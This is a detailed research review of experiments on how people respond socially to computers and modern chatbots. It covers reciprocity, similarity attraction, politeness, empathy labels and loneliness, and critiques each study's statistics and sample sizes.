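*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports an early CASA experiment on whether people would help a machine without getting anything in return. Seventy-six people used a computer for what looked like a web search. Half received very useful information and half received mediocre information. In a second, apparently unrelated task, a computer asked them to help build a colour palette suited to human vision by comparing as many colours as they liked. Half worked on the same computer as before and half on another, identical one.

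After good help from a computer, people who stayed with it did an average of 11.0 comparisons for it, while those who switched to another computer did 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds compared with 60, and made fewer mistakes. Fogg and Nass found signs of retaliation too. After poor help, people who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than those who switched.

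The printed statistics cannot all be right. The difference in comparisons has a t of 14.60, which with 19 people per group implies a d of about 4.7, so the two groups would barely have overlapped. If 14.60 is an F statistic, which equals t squared when there are two groups, d would be about 1.2. That would fit the reported significance levels better, but it is a guess. It would still be a very large effect from a small sample, and an effect of that kind disappeared when the politeness experiment was repeated. Fogg and Nass also had no human partner for comparison.

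Later experiments suggest that people take more advice from a person who has taken theirs but do not do the same with machines, although the human and machine results come from separate studies. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, participants showed this effect with partners they believed to be human, even when a single partner became more or less open to advice over time. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* describes a similar experiment with a computer and a robot. Participants did not rely more on a machine that had followed their judgments, and if anything relied on it slightly less.

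However, *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* found that trust and empathy were higher when a computer agent told people it had helped them than when an agent gave no help. Participants didn't see the agents as separate individuals, even when the agents had different colours. This complicates experiments like Fogg and Nass's, in which people are supposed to owe the favour to one machine and not to an identical one.

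### Generosity towards bots

People also help those who have been generous to others. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested whether people do the same for bots. Their two preregistered experiments included a human comparison, which most work on reciprocity lacks.

In the first, 2,192 people played in groups of four, each with two people and two bots. Players sat in a ring and decided in every round how many of ten tokens to give to a neighbour. Tokens were worth money and doubled in value when given away. Before deciding, each player learned what that neighbour had just given to somebody else. The bots matched that amount. Some groups knew which players were bots, while the others believed everyone was human.

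People gave about half a token less per round in groups they knew included bots. The drop came from those who had to give to a bot, and whether they would receive from one made no difference. They cared as much about their own reputation as other participants did, but they thought a bot was less deserving of help.

In the second experiment, 1,985 people made 16 decisions about giving away a single token, and nobody was misled about who was a bot. Some of these decisions come close to the four-group test that CASA's stronger claim requires. When the possible recipient was a person, 68 per cent of participants gave the token to someone who had been generous to another person, and 16 per cent gave it to someone who had kept their own token, a gap of 52 percentage points. For bots, the figures were 43 and 12 per cent, a gap of 31 points. Participants therefore rewarded generosity in bots, but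 only about three-fifths as much as in people.

The bots also affected how people treated each other. Someone who had given to a bot received the token 63 per cent of the time, slightly less than someone who had given to a person. Someone who had refused a bot was more likely to be forgiven than someone who had refused a person (22 per cent compared with 16 per cent).

One obvious explanation is that a bot has no use for money. Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants what would happen to the bots' tokens. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that people reciprocated towards machines as much as towards humans when a human would receive the machine's earnings. But Harrell and Traeger cite earlier work in which people were less generous to bots even when the money went to a third person, so this explanation is probably incomplete. Harrell and Traeger's bots were also very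 simple, with only a picture of a robot and a letter for a name.

People also judge some actions differently when a language model acts for somebody else. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,658 people judged how socially appropriate various actions would be in games about sharing money. They considered low offers less appropriate from a model than from a human, but no more acceptable to reject. They considered generous offers more acceptable to reject when they came from a model. These judgments about norms may not match what people do with their own money. Among earlier experiments with real offers, one found that people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers, while a more recent one found that people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI.

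### Comforting a chatbot

If people give less to machines because machines do not seem to need anything, they should give more to a machine that appears to suffer. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* links altruism towards machines to how much people think the machines can feel. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested a similar idea with a chatbot that made mistakes.

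The study's 244 participants labelled 20 images with help from an AI, which was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last eight. The AI then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours, in a conversation that was scripted except for some replies from GPT-4. The researchers varied whether the AI was called Jamie or AI-Bot-002, whether it expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

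Each of the three cues made people's replies more comforting. Only emotional language significantly increased people's willingness to help the chatbot with its work, from 3.76 to 4.11 on a five-point scale (d ≈ 0.3). People only reported their willingness and did not have to do any extra work.

The comfort was modest. Li and colleagues scored it from 1 to 9, with scores up to 3 for replies that offered none, and analysed the logarithms of the scores. Converted back, the typical score was about 1.7 for the plainest chatbot and 4.4 for the one with all three cues. A score of 4.4 corresponds to remarks like "don't worry, we all make mistakes". Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because replies that acknowledged the chatbot's feelings scored higher, and a chatbot that listed its technical problems in a neutral tone expressed few feelings to acknowledge.

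## Which social effects have been found with today's chatbots?

In the 1990s, Nass and his co-workers studied more than politeness and returned favours. They also reported that people liked computers with personalities similar to their own, cooperated with a computer as a teammate and judged computer voices by gender stereotypes. In 2000 Youngme Moon, one of those co-workers, reported that people confided in a computer that had first given them information about itself.

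Nearly all modern tests of these ideas are conceptual replications, in which researchers replace the scripted desktop program with a chatbot and usually change the task and questions too.

### Liking a similar personality

In 1995 Nass and four co-workers paired 48 people, some with dominant and some with submissive personalities, with a computer whose text was either assertive or tentative. People preferred the computer whose style matched their own personality. This effect, called similarity attraction, is well documented between people, but early evidence that it extends to machines was mixed. According to *Vibe Check* (2025), Isbister and Nass found that people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own, and a later test with a text-based health assistant found no significant benefit from matching personalities.

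*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 in three experiments, and 100 people were recruited for each. Every participant chatted with two versions of the model, named Pat and Alex, and knew that both were AI. They then rated six statements about each version from −2 to 2, including "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar". The average of the six ratings was that version's affiliation score.

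In the first experiment, one version of the chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. On average, the 89 people in the analysis felt closer to the calm version (d = 0.62). People who were more anxious gave the anxious version higher scores (a correlation of 0.30), but anxiety had no detectable relationship with scores for the calm version. Anxious people may still have preferred the calm version, but by a smaller margin than others did.

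The second experiment compared an extroverted version with an introverted one. Among the 97 people in the analysis, extroverts gave the extroverted version higher scores (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts showed no such preference for the introverted one (0.02). Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are harder to convey in a short chat.

The third experiment gives the clearest result. The researchers preregistered it and set the chatbot's personality themselves instead of relying on chance resemblance to participants. Each participant completed a personality questionnaire measuring extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. One version of GPT-4.1 then imitated the participant's profile, and the other imitated its exact opposite. Participants felt closer to the version that mirrored them (d = 0.57, with a 95 per cent interval from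 0.36 to 0.78), and 64 per cent gave it the higher score.

However, the mirror was often also the more pleasant chatbot, because an agreeable, emotionally stable person gets a pleasant mirror and an unpleasant opposite. The mirroring versions wrote more positive messages (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74), and agreeable participants preferred their mirror most strongly. We would expect the same pattern if people simply liked pleasant chatbots, as they had in the first experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have each participant also chat with the mirror of another, randomly chosen participant, so that each chatbot personality is tested with both the person it matches and someone it doesn't.

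The questionnaire also makes the result hard to interpret. Two of the six statements ask directly about being similar or different, so people who merely noticed a resemblance would score higher on affiliation. The researchers also told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. Anyone who followed that instruction was judging the chatbot as a person on purpose, so the experiments reveal little about mindless responses. (OneReach.ai, the company whose platform ran the chats, partly funded the work. The paper states that the funders had no role in it.)

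By contrast, a much larger experiment found little or no benefit from matching the model's personality to the participant's. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as the value of space exploration, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model an extroverted or introverted style and a position for or against. Introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and competent, which is the opposite of similarity attraction.

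People did find a model that agreed with their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Eder and colleagues count this as similarity attraction too, but people who believe a claim also have an ordinary reason to think that whoever agrees with it is competent, and they might judge a newspaper article the same way.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Participants in the larger one used a single version of the model, argued with it instead of chatting, and rated its trustworthiness and competence more than their closeness to it. Still, an effect that appears in a friendly chat and may partly reflect a liking for pleasantness is a weaker finding than the general rule Nass and his co-workers proposed.

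### Working with a computer as a teammate

In the teammate experiment, sharing an evaluation with the computer changed students' behaviour, but the team label had no detectable effect. Students who shared an evaluation also described themselves as much more cooperative (F = 27.90, which implies a d of about 1.4).

The experiment by Nass and colleagues cannot rule out a medium effect of the label. They argued that their sample was large enough to detect an effect, because the F statistic for the label was below 1 on every measure, but that reasoning is unreliable. For feeling part of a team, the F of 0.88 corresponds to a d of about 0.25 in one direction or the other, and with 28 students per group the 95 per cent interval could reach nearly 0.8.

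Nobody appears to have tested this design with a modern chatbot. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) examined a different situation, in which an AI assistant joined a team of several people. The teams picked up the AI's words for things they were working on, but their pronouns suggested that they treated it as an outsider and that its presence drew the humans closer together. The experiment varied the AI's voice and helpfulness, not whether it would be evaluated together with the team, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 1996 result.

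A repeat of the study should include a group whose evaluation depends on a printed list of rankings, to check whether people move towards the list as much as they do towards a chatbot.

### Gender stereotypes

Nass, Moon and Green reported in 1997 that a voice was enough to trigger gender stereotypes. Forty people used computers that taught and evaluated with recorded male or female voices. They found praise from a male voice more convincing than the same praise from a female voice. They also thought the female-voiced computer taught love and relationships better, and the male-voiced one taught technical subjects better.

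The most important result is that a different recording did better on each subject, as a stereotype would predict. If people had merely liked one recording more, it should have done better on both. But with only 40 people, the experiment could not measure the size of the switch precisely.

Evidence on chatbots is less direct. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* pooled 82 samples from 42 articles and found that human-like chatbots generally influenced customers positively, though the effect varied with the chatbot's gender. This doesn't show whether customers trust a male chatbot more on technical questions and a female one more on personal questions. The personality experiments don't show this either, because the names they used, Pat and Alex, are given to both men and women.

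It is therefore still unclear whether people apply gender stereotypes to today's chatbots. A fair test could have a chatbot with a voice mode give the same explanations in a male and a female voice, on one technical and one personal subject. In a text chat, a name would have to replace the voice, and it may be a much weaker cue.

### Answering one confidence with another

In Moon's study, participants were interviewed by a computer that displayed a fact about itself before some of the questions. For example, it displayed a message that it rarely got to use its potential because most users never needed its full speed, and then asked about the participant's biggest disappointment in life. People gave more intimate answers when the computer shared information about itself first and moved gradually from casual to personal questions. That information was all about its hardware and use, and it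 never claimed to have feelings.

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 experiments on health chatbots. In six of them, the chatbot talked about itself. One described its eating habits, while others said they felt anxious about exams before asking users about their own experiences. These false statements are stronger social cues than a remark about processor speed.

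The question has therefore been tested, but the review does not settle it. The review identified 11 techniques, including self-disclosure, empathy, humour and small talk, but found too few studies of most of them to compare their effects. It counted the amount that users disclosed as one form of "use", and the average effect on use was close to zero. But that average also includes people's intentions to use a chatbot, and the effects of techniques unrelated to confiding.

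The earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that people disclosed about as much to machines as to other people does not answer the question either, because it compares machines with human partners. Moon claims that people disclose more to a machine when it first discloses information about itself.

Even a clear positive result could have a less social explanation, because a chatbot that talks about itself also shows the user how long and how personal an answer should be. Researchers could check this by showing a control group the same text as a sample answer in the instructions.

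### Friendly wording and what people think of it

In a text chat, most social cues have to come from the wording. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled experiments on such cues in text-based chatbots in general. Qin and colleagues did the same for health chatbots, combining 25 of their 31 studies with 4,525 participants in total.

The health chatbots with better social skills received better evaluations, with g = 0.45. The table gives the four averages.

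| Outcome | Average effect (g, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of the chatbot, such as liking, trust and satisfaction | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.66) |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) |
| Use of the chatbot, including intentions to use it | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.50) |

The contrast between evaluations and use resembles the one in marketing research, where customers judged machines more harshly than people but bought from them anyway. In both cases, people's opinions of a machine poorly predict what they do with it. For preference data, the evaluations matter more, because developers record people's judgments of the answers.

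Some of the techniques also made the chatbots more useful. The review counts explaining a diagnosis and remembering what the user said earlier as social skills, but people would have good reason to rate a chatbot higher for either, even if they saw it purely as a tool. Study quality is also a concern, since the reviewers judged only one of the 25 studies to have a low risk of bias and 11 to have a high risk.

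The effect on use was smaller in newer studies, by 0.04 for each year of publication. For psychological outcomes the drop was 0.26 a year, which would reduce the average effect to zero in about two years. That figure is hard to take literally, because those studies all appeared after 2019 and cover only a few years. The effect on evaluations showed no significant trend. The literature search ended in December 2023, so the review contains little evidence about recent language models.

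### Polite advice from a language model

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested different ways of wording advice with GPT-4o. Unlike the early experiments on people's politeness to machines, this study looked at a machine's politeness to its users. The 158 participants imagined being about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and told the chatbot about it. It answered in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version suggested an alternative and left the choice to them. The third version hesitated and let a criticism slip before correcting itself.

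People who received polite advice felt less angry than those who received direct advice (d = 0.70), felt less pressure on their freedom to choose (d = 0.77) and found the message more persuasive (d = 0.81). One participant wrote of the direct version, "I don't want a technological parent". In written answers, 33 per cent of responses to polite advice expressed an intention to change, compared with 11 per cent of responses to direct advice.

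The analysis treated each person's responses to the two scenarios as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in anger (d = 0.70) would still be clearly significant after correcting for this, with 51 people in the direct group and 55 in the polite group.

It is less clear that people were reacting to a social actor. The direct version was bossy as well as plain, with sentences like "You should not use a hosepipe", and a leaflet with the same wording might also annoy people. The polite messages sometimes gave a reason for the advice, which could have made them more persuasive. The situations were also imaginary, so nobody had to give up a meal they wanted.

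In this experiment, people responded better to considerate messages than to human-sounding ones. Participants described the hesitant version as human-like, and some compared it to a sarcastic friend. But it made them about as angry as the direct version did, and they found it less persuasive than the polite version. Several participants did, however, call the polite messages bland or boring.

### A customer service chatbot, seven years later

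Few experiments on chatbot wording have been repeated closely enough to compare the results. One that has been was reported in *Menselijke chatbots* (Dutch for "human-like chatbots"; Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, 2019). In it, 125 people talked to a travel company's customer service chatbot, which wrote either in a plain style or in a "conversational human voice", with personal messages, informal language and phrases that invited a response. The conversational style gave people a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone. This feeling in turn improved their attitude to the brand and made the brand seem warmer, but not more competent.

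*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) presents its study as a near-replication because the technology had changed too much for an exact repeat. The human voice again increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original study. The human voice had no significant total effect on warmth or competence.

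The replication's null result for warmth is not a clear failure to replicate the 2019 study, because the two results concern different effects. The 2019 study reported an indirect effect, meaning that the human voice raised social presence and people who felt more social presence also saw more warmth. The replication's null result is for the total effect, which includes that path and every other way the wording might influence warmth. An indirect effect can exist without a detectable total effect, for instance if informal language also strikes some people as insincere.

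The evidence for indirect effects is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style but could not randomly assign how much social presence people felt. Someone in a good mood might report more social presence and a better opinion of the brand without either causing the other.

The smaller effects could mean that friendly wording now makes less of an impression, or that the original study overestimated an effect that hasn't changed. The replication is stronger evidence that the wording has some effect than that the effect has shrunk over time.

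### More human-like, but not more trusted

In the broadest experiment with a language model, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,400 people, 400 from each of six countries, to chat with GPT-4o in their own language. They independently varied two sets of cues, one for presentation (a human emoji, a name, informal language and a varying response speed) and one for sociability (empathy, warmth, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style). Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

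With both sets of cues, the chatbot's human-likeness rating rose by 0.39 on a five-point scale. That is an effect size (d) of roughly 0.3, estimated from how much ratings varied in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. Presentation alone raised the rating by 0.20 and sociability alone by 0.18, so their effects seem simply to add up. Neither set of cues made people think the chatbot was significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

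The combined increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With only about 100 people per version in each country, this is weak evidence that the countries differ. These results also do not fully support the paper's summary, which describes a reliable increase across all the countries.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with survey questions and a game played for money. Human-like design did not consistently increase trust. They report that a design which raised trust or engagement in one country could lower it in another. A developer who pools ratings from several countries could therefore find no average effect even if the design influenced people in each one.

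Their earlier experiment, with 1,100 people in ten countries, may explain why adding a name or an emoji has a limited effect. When participants described in their own words what made a chatbot seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well it understood their point of view and 23 per cent its response speed. A modern chatbot already converses fluently without added cues. The plain version in these experiments therefore differs greatly from the black-and-white text of the 1990s, and the comparison measures only the effect of the extra cues.

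Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, although 75 per cent had rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree in a questionnaire. People may give such a rating without holding any firm belief about whether the chatbot is conscious.

### Findings and verdicts

In the table, "held" means that a modern test found the effect, and "weakened" means that the effect was smaller or less consistent than originally claimed. "Open" means that related studies exist but do not isolate the effect. "Untested" means that nobody appears to have run the relevant test with a modern chatbot.

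| Finding | Earlier result | Modern evidence | Type of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like a personality similar to their own | 48 people preferred a matching computer | Castiello and colleagues: d = 0.57 for a mirrored profile. Eder and colleagues: little or no benefit among 1,000 people | Conceptual replications | Weakened |
| A shared evaluation makes a computer a teammate | 56 students; those sharing an evaluation conformed more | None with the same design | None | Untested |
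| A team label makes a computer a teammate | No detectable effect in the same experiment | None with the same design | None | Untested, and not found originally |
| People apply gender stereotypes to voices | 40 people judged male and female voices differently | Effects of human-like design vary with a chatbot's gender | Indirect evidence | Open |
| People answer a machine's self-disclosure with their own | More intimate answers when the computer disclosed first | Six health chatbot studies, pooled with other techniques | Conceptual tests, no separate average | Open |
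| A conversational human voice improves attitudes to a brand | 125 people, effect through social presence | *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*: same direction, generally smaller effects | Near-replication | Weakened |
| Social skills improve evaluations of a chatbot | Mixed results in single studies | Qin and colleagues: g = 0.45 for evaluations, no reliable effect on use | Meta-analysis of studies up to 2023 | Held for evaluations; open for recent models |
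| Polite advice provokes less resistance | Found between people and with earlier machines | Cox and colleagues: d = 0.70 for anger, in imagined situations | Conceptual replication | Held |
| Human-like design increases trust | A common assumption | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues: higher human-likeness ratings, but no general increase in trust | New experiment in six countries | Not supported as a general rule |

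## Why do some effects last while others fade or reverse?

People may react differently to a chatbot's replies than to a person's because the wording usually differs or because they know a machine wrote them. To separate these effects, researchers can give people the same kind of text and vary only whether it is labeled as written by a person or a machine. If people respond to social cues without considering the source, the label should make little difference.

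### Sympathy from a machine

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply from a language model, labelled as written by either an AI or a person. They rated replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Participants also found a reply labelled as human less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped with it. The difference between the labels came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing someone's feelings or caring about them.

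In the first of the nine studies, the human label raised empathy ratings by d = 0.34. Unlike the politeness effect, this one appeared again when an outsider closely repeated the study. Zhao (2025) did so in a course project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, using a different language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 people left after exclusions, the effect was d = 0.47, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

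The penalty for the AI label may be partly logical. "I feel your pain" is untrue if a machine wrote it, so someone asked how much the writer shared their feelings has good reason to give a lower score. This reasoning is a weaker explanation of why the label also changed how participants themselves felt.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a weaker penalty for the AI label when people judged advice meant for a friend facing a break-up rather than for themselves. The researchers used 100 texts that earlier readers had found the most human-sounding, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any of four ratings. However, the researchers used a strict threshold (p < 0.01), and all four averages were lowest under the AI label for both human and GPT-4 texts.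 They also excluded nearly a third of the original participants, who could not recall what the label said.

The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page and added an emoji of a robot or of people. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and of emotional empathy (d = 0.21), the impression that the writer shared the reader's feelings. Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited. Together, their experiments suggest that an AI label lowers ratings slightly when people notice it.

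Participants also rated GPT-4's texts higher in quality than the human ones under either label, by d = 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. Other researchers have found the same advantage with accurate labels. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people, who preferred AI replies even when they knew who had written each one. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people mostly chose to receive a human reply, but rated the AI replies higher when they did choose them.

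Labeling an answer as AI-written therefore lowers its ratings, while the AI's wording often raises them. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reaches the same conclusion. The wording matters more for preference data because both answers being compared usually come from a machine.

### Getting to know a stranger

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the label also affects closeness. In the study, 492 university students in Germany exchanged written answers to set questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by six other students and the rest by PaLM 2, an older Google language model, in the roles of six invented students. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pictures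 of two circles with increasing overlap.

When everyone believed the partner was human, the result depended on the type of question. After personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, people felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.5 compared with 3.9, d about 0.36). After small talk, the real students scored higher (4.3 compared with 3.8), but the difference was not significant. Across both types of question, the AI had no advantage.

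The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. But six human and six AI partners are too few to rule out some other difference between the two groups. The real students had also written their answers quickly, with a suggested limit of 90 seconds each, and nobody had asked them to try to make a friend.

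Kleinert and colleagues then varied the label, using only the personal questions. People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it (3.7 compared with 4.2, d about 0.24) and wrote shorter answers (182 words compared with 198). The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this claim, since they imply that AI and human answers both scored about 3.7 under the AI label. But the AI's advantage did not differ significantly between the two labels (p = 0.155), so the study does not establish the claim. With roughly 80 to 85 people in each group, it could reliably detect a change in that advantage only if the change was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

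During the conversation, closeness also rose almost as much with a partner labeled as an AI (1.0 point) as with one labeled as a human (1.2 points).

### Sharing good news

In the first two studies of *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn, 2024), 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportively the partner responded, but not on whether they thought it was human.

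Sample size alone does not explain the conflict with Rubin and colleagues. If the 801 people were split about evenly between the two kinds of partner, the two studies together would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.34, although they could have missed one of 0.1. Perhaps people care less about the source when they share good news than when they want sympathy. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the label and the kind of news.

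In a further study with 201 people, a supportive conversation with ChatGPT made people feel more socially connected than one with a less supportive human. Because the two partners weren't equally supportive, this shows that conversational style can matter more than whether the partner is human, not that chatbots are better company. A last study, with 401 people, found that chatbots may lose some of this benefit when they claim to be too human.

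### Making an effort for a human

Two older experiments measured what people did as well as how they rated their partner. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003), 130 students discussed the desert survival task, which Nass and colleagues had also used, in typed messages with a partner. Everyone received replies from the same scripts, but half believed the replies came from a computer program and half from a student in the next room.

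People wrote more to the supposed student than to the supposed program, averaging 35 words per message compared with 28. They also made over four times as many relational remarks, such as compliments, advice, personal details and sarcasm (11.9 compared with 2.8, d about 1.1). When the script was bossy, assertive students became hostile towards a supposed person but hardly ever towards a supposed program. Yet students considered the two partners equally expert.

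This is strong evidence that people don't treat computers exactly like people, but weaker evidence about why. A student in 2003 had good reason to think a program would not understand sarcasm or appreciate a compliment, so leaving them out saved effort. If students left them out for that reason, the gap should be smaller with a language model that responds sensibly to both.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, secretly filmed 40 students during a mock job interview. The interviewer was always the same recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for a human on a poor connection or a talking computer. Students told it was human smiled during 13 per cent of the questions, compared with 8 per cent for students told it was a computer. The students told it was human also more often spoke again to fill a silence after finishing an answer (47 per cent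 compared with 28). Aharoni and Fridlund interpret this as impression management, an effort to make a good impression on someone whose opinion has consequences.

The students' ratings of the interviewer showed no clear effect of the label, but the experiment had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting one. Many students also doubted that the "human" was real, which would normally weaken the label's effect. The judges coded 15 kinds of behaviour, but Aharoni and Fridlund included only smiling and silence-filling in the final analysis, dropping the others for reasons such as unreliable coding or low statistical power. Both showed an effect, but this is less convincing than if they had been the only two behaviours coded.

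### Judging the next person

A label can also influence how people judge others afterwards. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) asked people to work with a partner for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, but half the participants were told it was an AI and half that it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, which read "Im bearly full!"

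People who had worked with a labelled AI gave Taylor's caption lower ratings in both experiments (d = 0.24 in each, with 500 and 526 people analysed). In the second experiment, they also gave lower ratings when they believed Taylor would never see the ratings (d = 0.21), so politeness to Taylor doesn't fully explain the difference.

One possible reason is that people's attitude in the conversations may have partly carried over. They were more demanding towards the labelled AI, treated it more as a means to an end and showed less warmth, though they were not detectably less polite. The AI's instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions, so the label was not the only difference. Because nobody worked alone, the experiments cannot show whether working with an AI makes people harsher or working with a person makes them kinder.

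### Six explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people's social reactions to machines appear, weaken or reverse. The table summarizes each one and what we should see if it is right.

| Explanation | Main idea | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless response | Social cues set off social habits automatically | The same words get nearly the same reaction under either label, especially from people who are busy |
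| Novelty | People react socially to a technology until they get used to it | Reactions weaken with experience and return with a new kind of machine |
| Media scripts | People learn separate routines for dealing with machines | Reactions to machines are habitual, but differ from reactions to people |
| Cue strength | Some cues are more powerful than others | A human-like voice or face produces stronger reactions than weaker cues do |
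| Threshold model | Realistic behaviour can make up for knowing that the partner is a machine | The label changes deliberate reactions but not automatic ones, and matters less as machines become more realistic |
| Selective publication | Small studies get published mainly when they find large effects | Early effects shrink in larger repeats, whatever the machine |

Gambino and colleagues introduced the idea of media scripts. They argue that people have now dealt with talking machines long enough to form habits specific to them. Lombard and Xu (2021) developed the account based on cue strength in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*. The threshold model comes from the psychologist Jim Blascovich's work on virtual reality. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

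### Habit or judgment?

The label experiments contradict the strongest version of the mindless account, in which the source makes no difference. They fit a weaker version, because people still warmed to a partner they believed was an AI and still preferred supportive replies to less supportive ones.

The label experiments described here do not establish that people think before they react to a label. The word "AI" could automatically lower people's expectations. If the penalty comes from deliberate thought, it should shrink when a second task distracts people, but none of these experiments included such a task.

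Media scripts would explain why people were more demanding towards a labelled AI, and perhaps also why most messages to Claude are blunt. But people who regard a chatbot as a tool would behave the same way without a learned script. The script explanation differs in that it depends on experience, since someone who has never used a chatbot cannot have a habit for it. Tey and colleagues found that the effect of working with a labelled AI on ratings of Taylor's caption did not detectably depend on people's experience with chatbots. This is only weak evidence against scripts, because the study excluded people who had used AI no more than once or twice.

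### Does the reaction wear off?

Heyselaar suggested that novelty could explain why the politeness effect did not reappear on a desktop computer. The best test of this would follow the same people as they get used to a machine. Guingrich and Graziano came close in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished.

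On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how much the chatbot or word game had human qualities such as consciousness and feelings. People who wanted company more on the first day attributed more of these qualities to the chatbot, and the correlation was about as strong on day 21 (0.38) as on day 7 (0.34). Loneliness did not predict the ratings, and wanting company did not predict how human the word games seemed. This suggests that people's motives help explain why some respond to a chatbot more socially than others do.

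Guingrich and Graziano's three-week study does not settle whether the reaction wears off, because a correlation can stay the same while everyone's ratings fall. They tested for trends in loneliness, social health and similar outcomes, but not in anthropomorphism. Three weeks is also short compared with the decades between the original politeness experiment and its repeat.

In long-term research on loneliness, a benefit may fade for a different reason. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study of first-year students in which texting with a chatbot appeared to reduce negative mood but eased loneliness less than texting with a stranger did. One of the researchers told 404 Media that people do report feeling better right after a conversation. Folk (2025), in *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection*,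 compares chatbots to junk food that satisfies people briefly but harms them in the long term.

*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study that surveyed 2,000 adults four times over a year. People who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more, and greater use was in turn linked to more loneliness. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so other changes in people's lives could explain both. None of this research shows that people stop reacting socially to chatbots. People could keep enjoying every conversation and still become lonelier if those conversations replaced time with friends.

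### More cues, or more believable ones?

Stronger human cues do not always produce stronger reactions. Folk and colleagues found that chatbots fared worse when they claimed too much humanity. In the experiments with GPT-4o described earlier, extra human touches made the chatbot seem more human but did not reliably increase trust. A cue may work only as long as people find it credible, which they can when a chatbot listens well but not when it claims to have had a difficult childhood.

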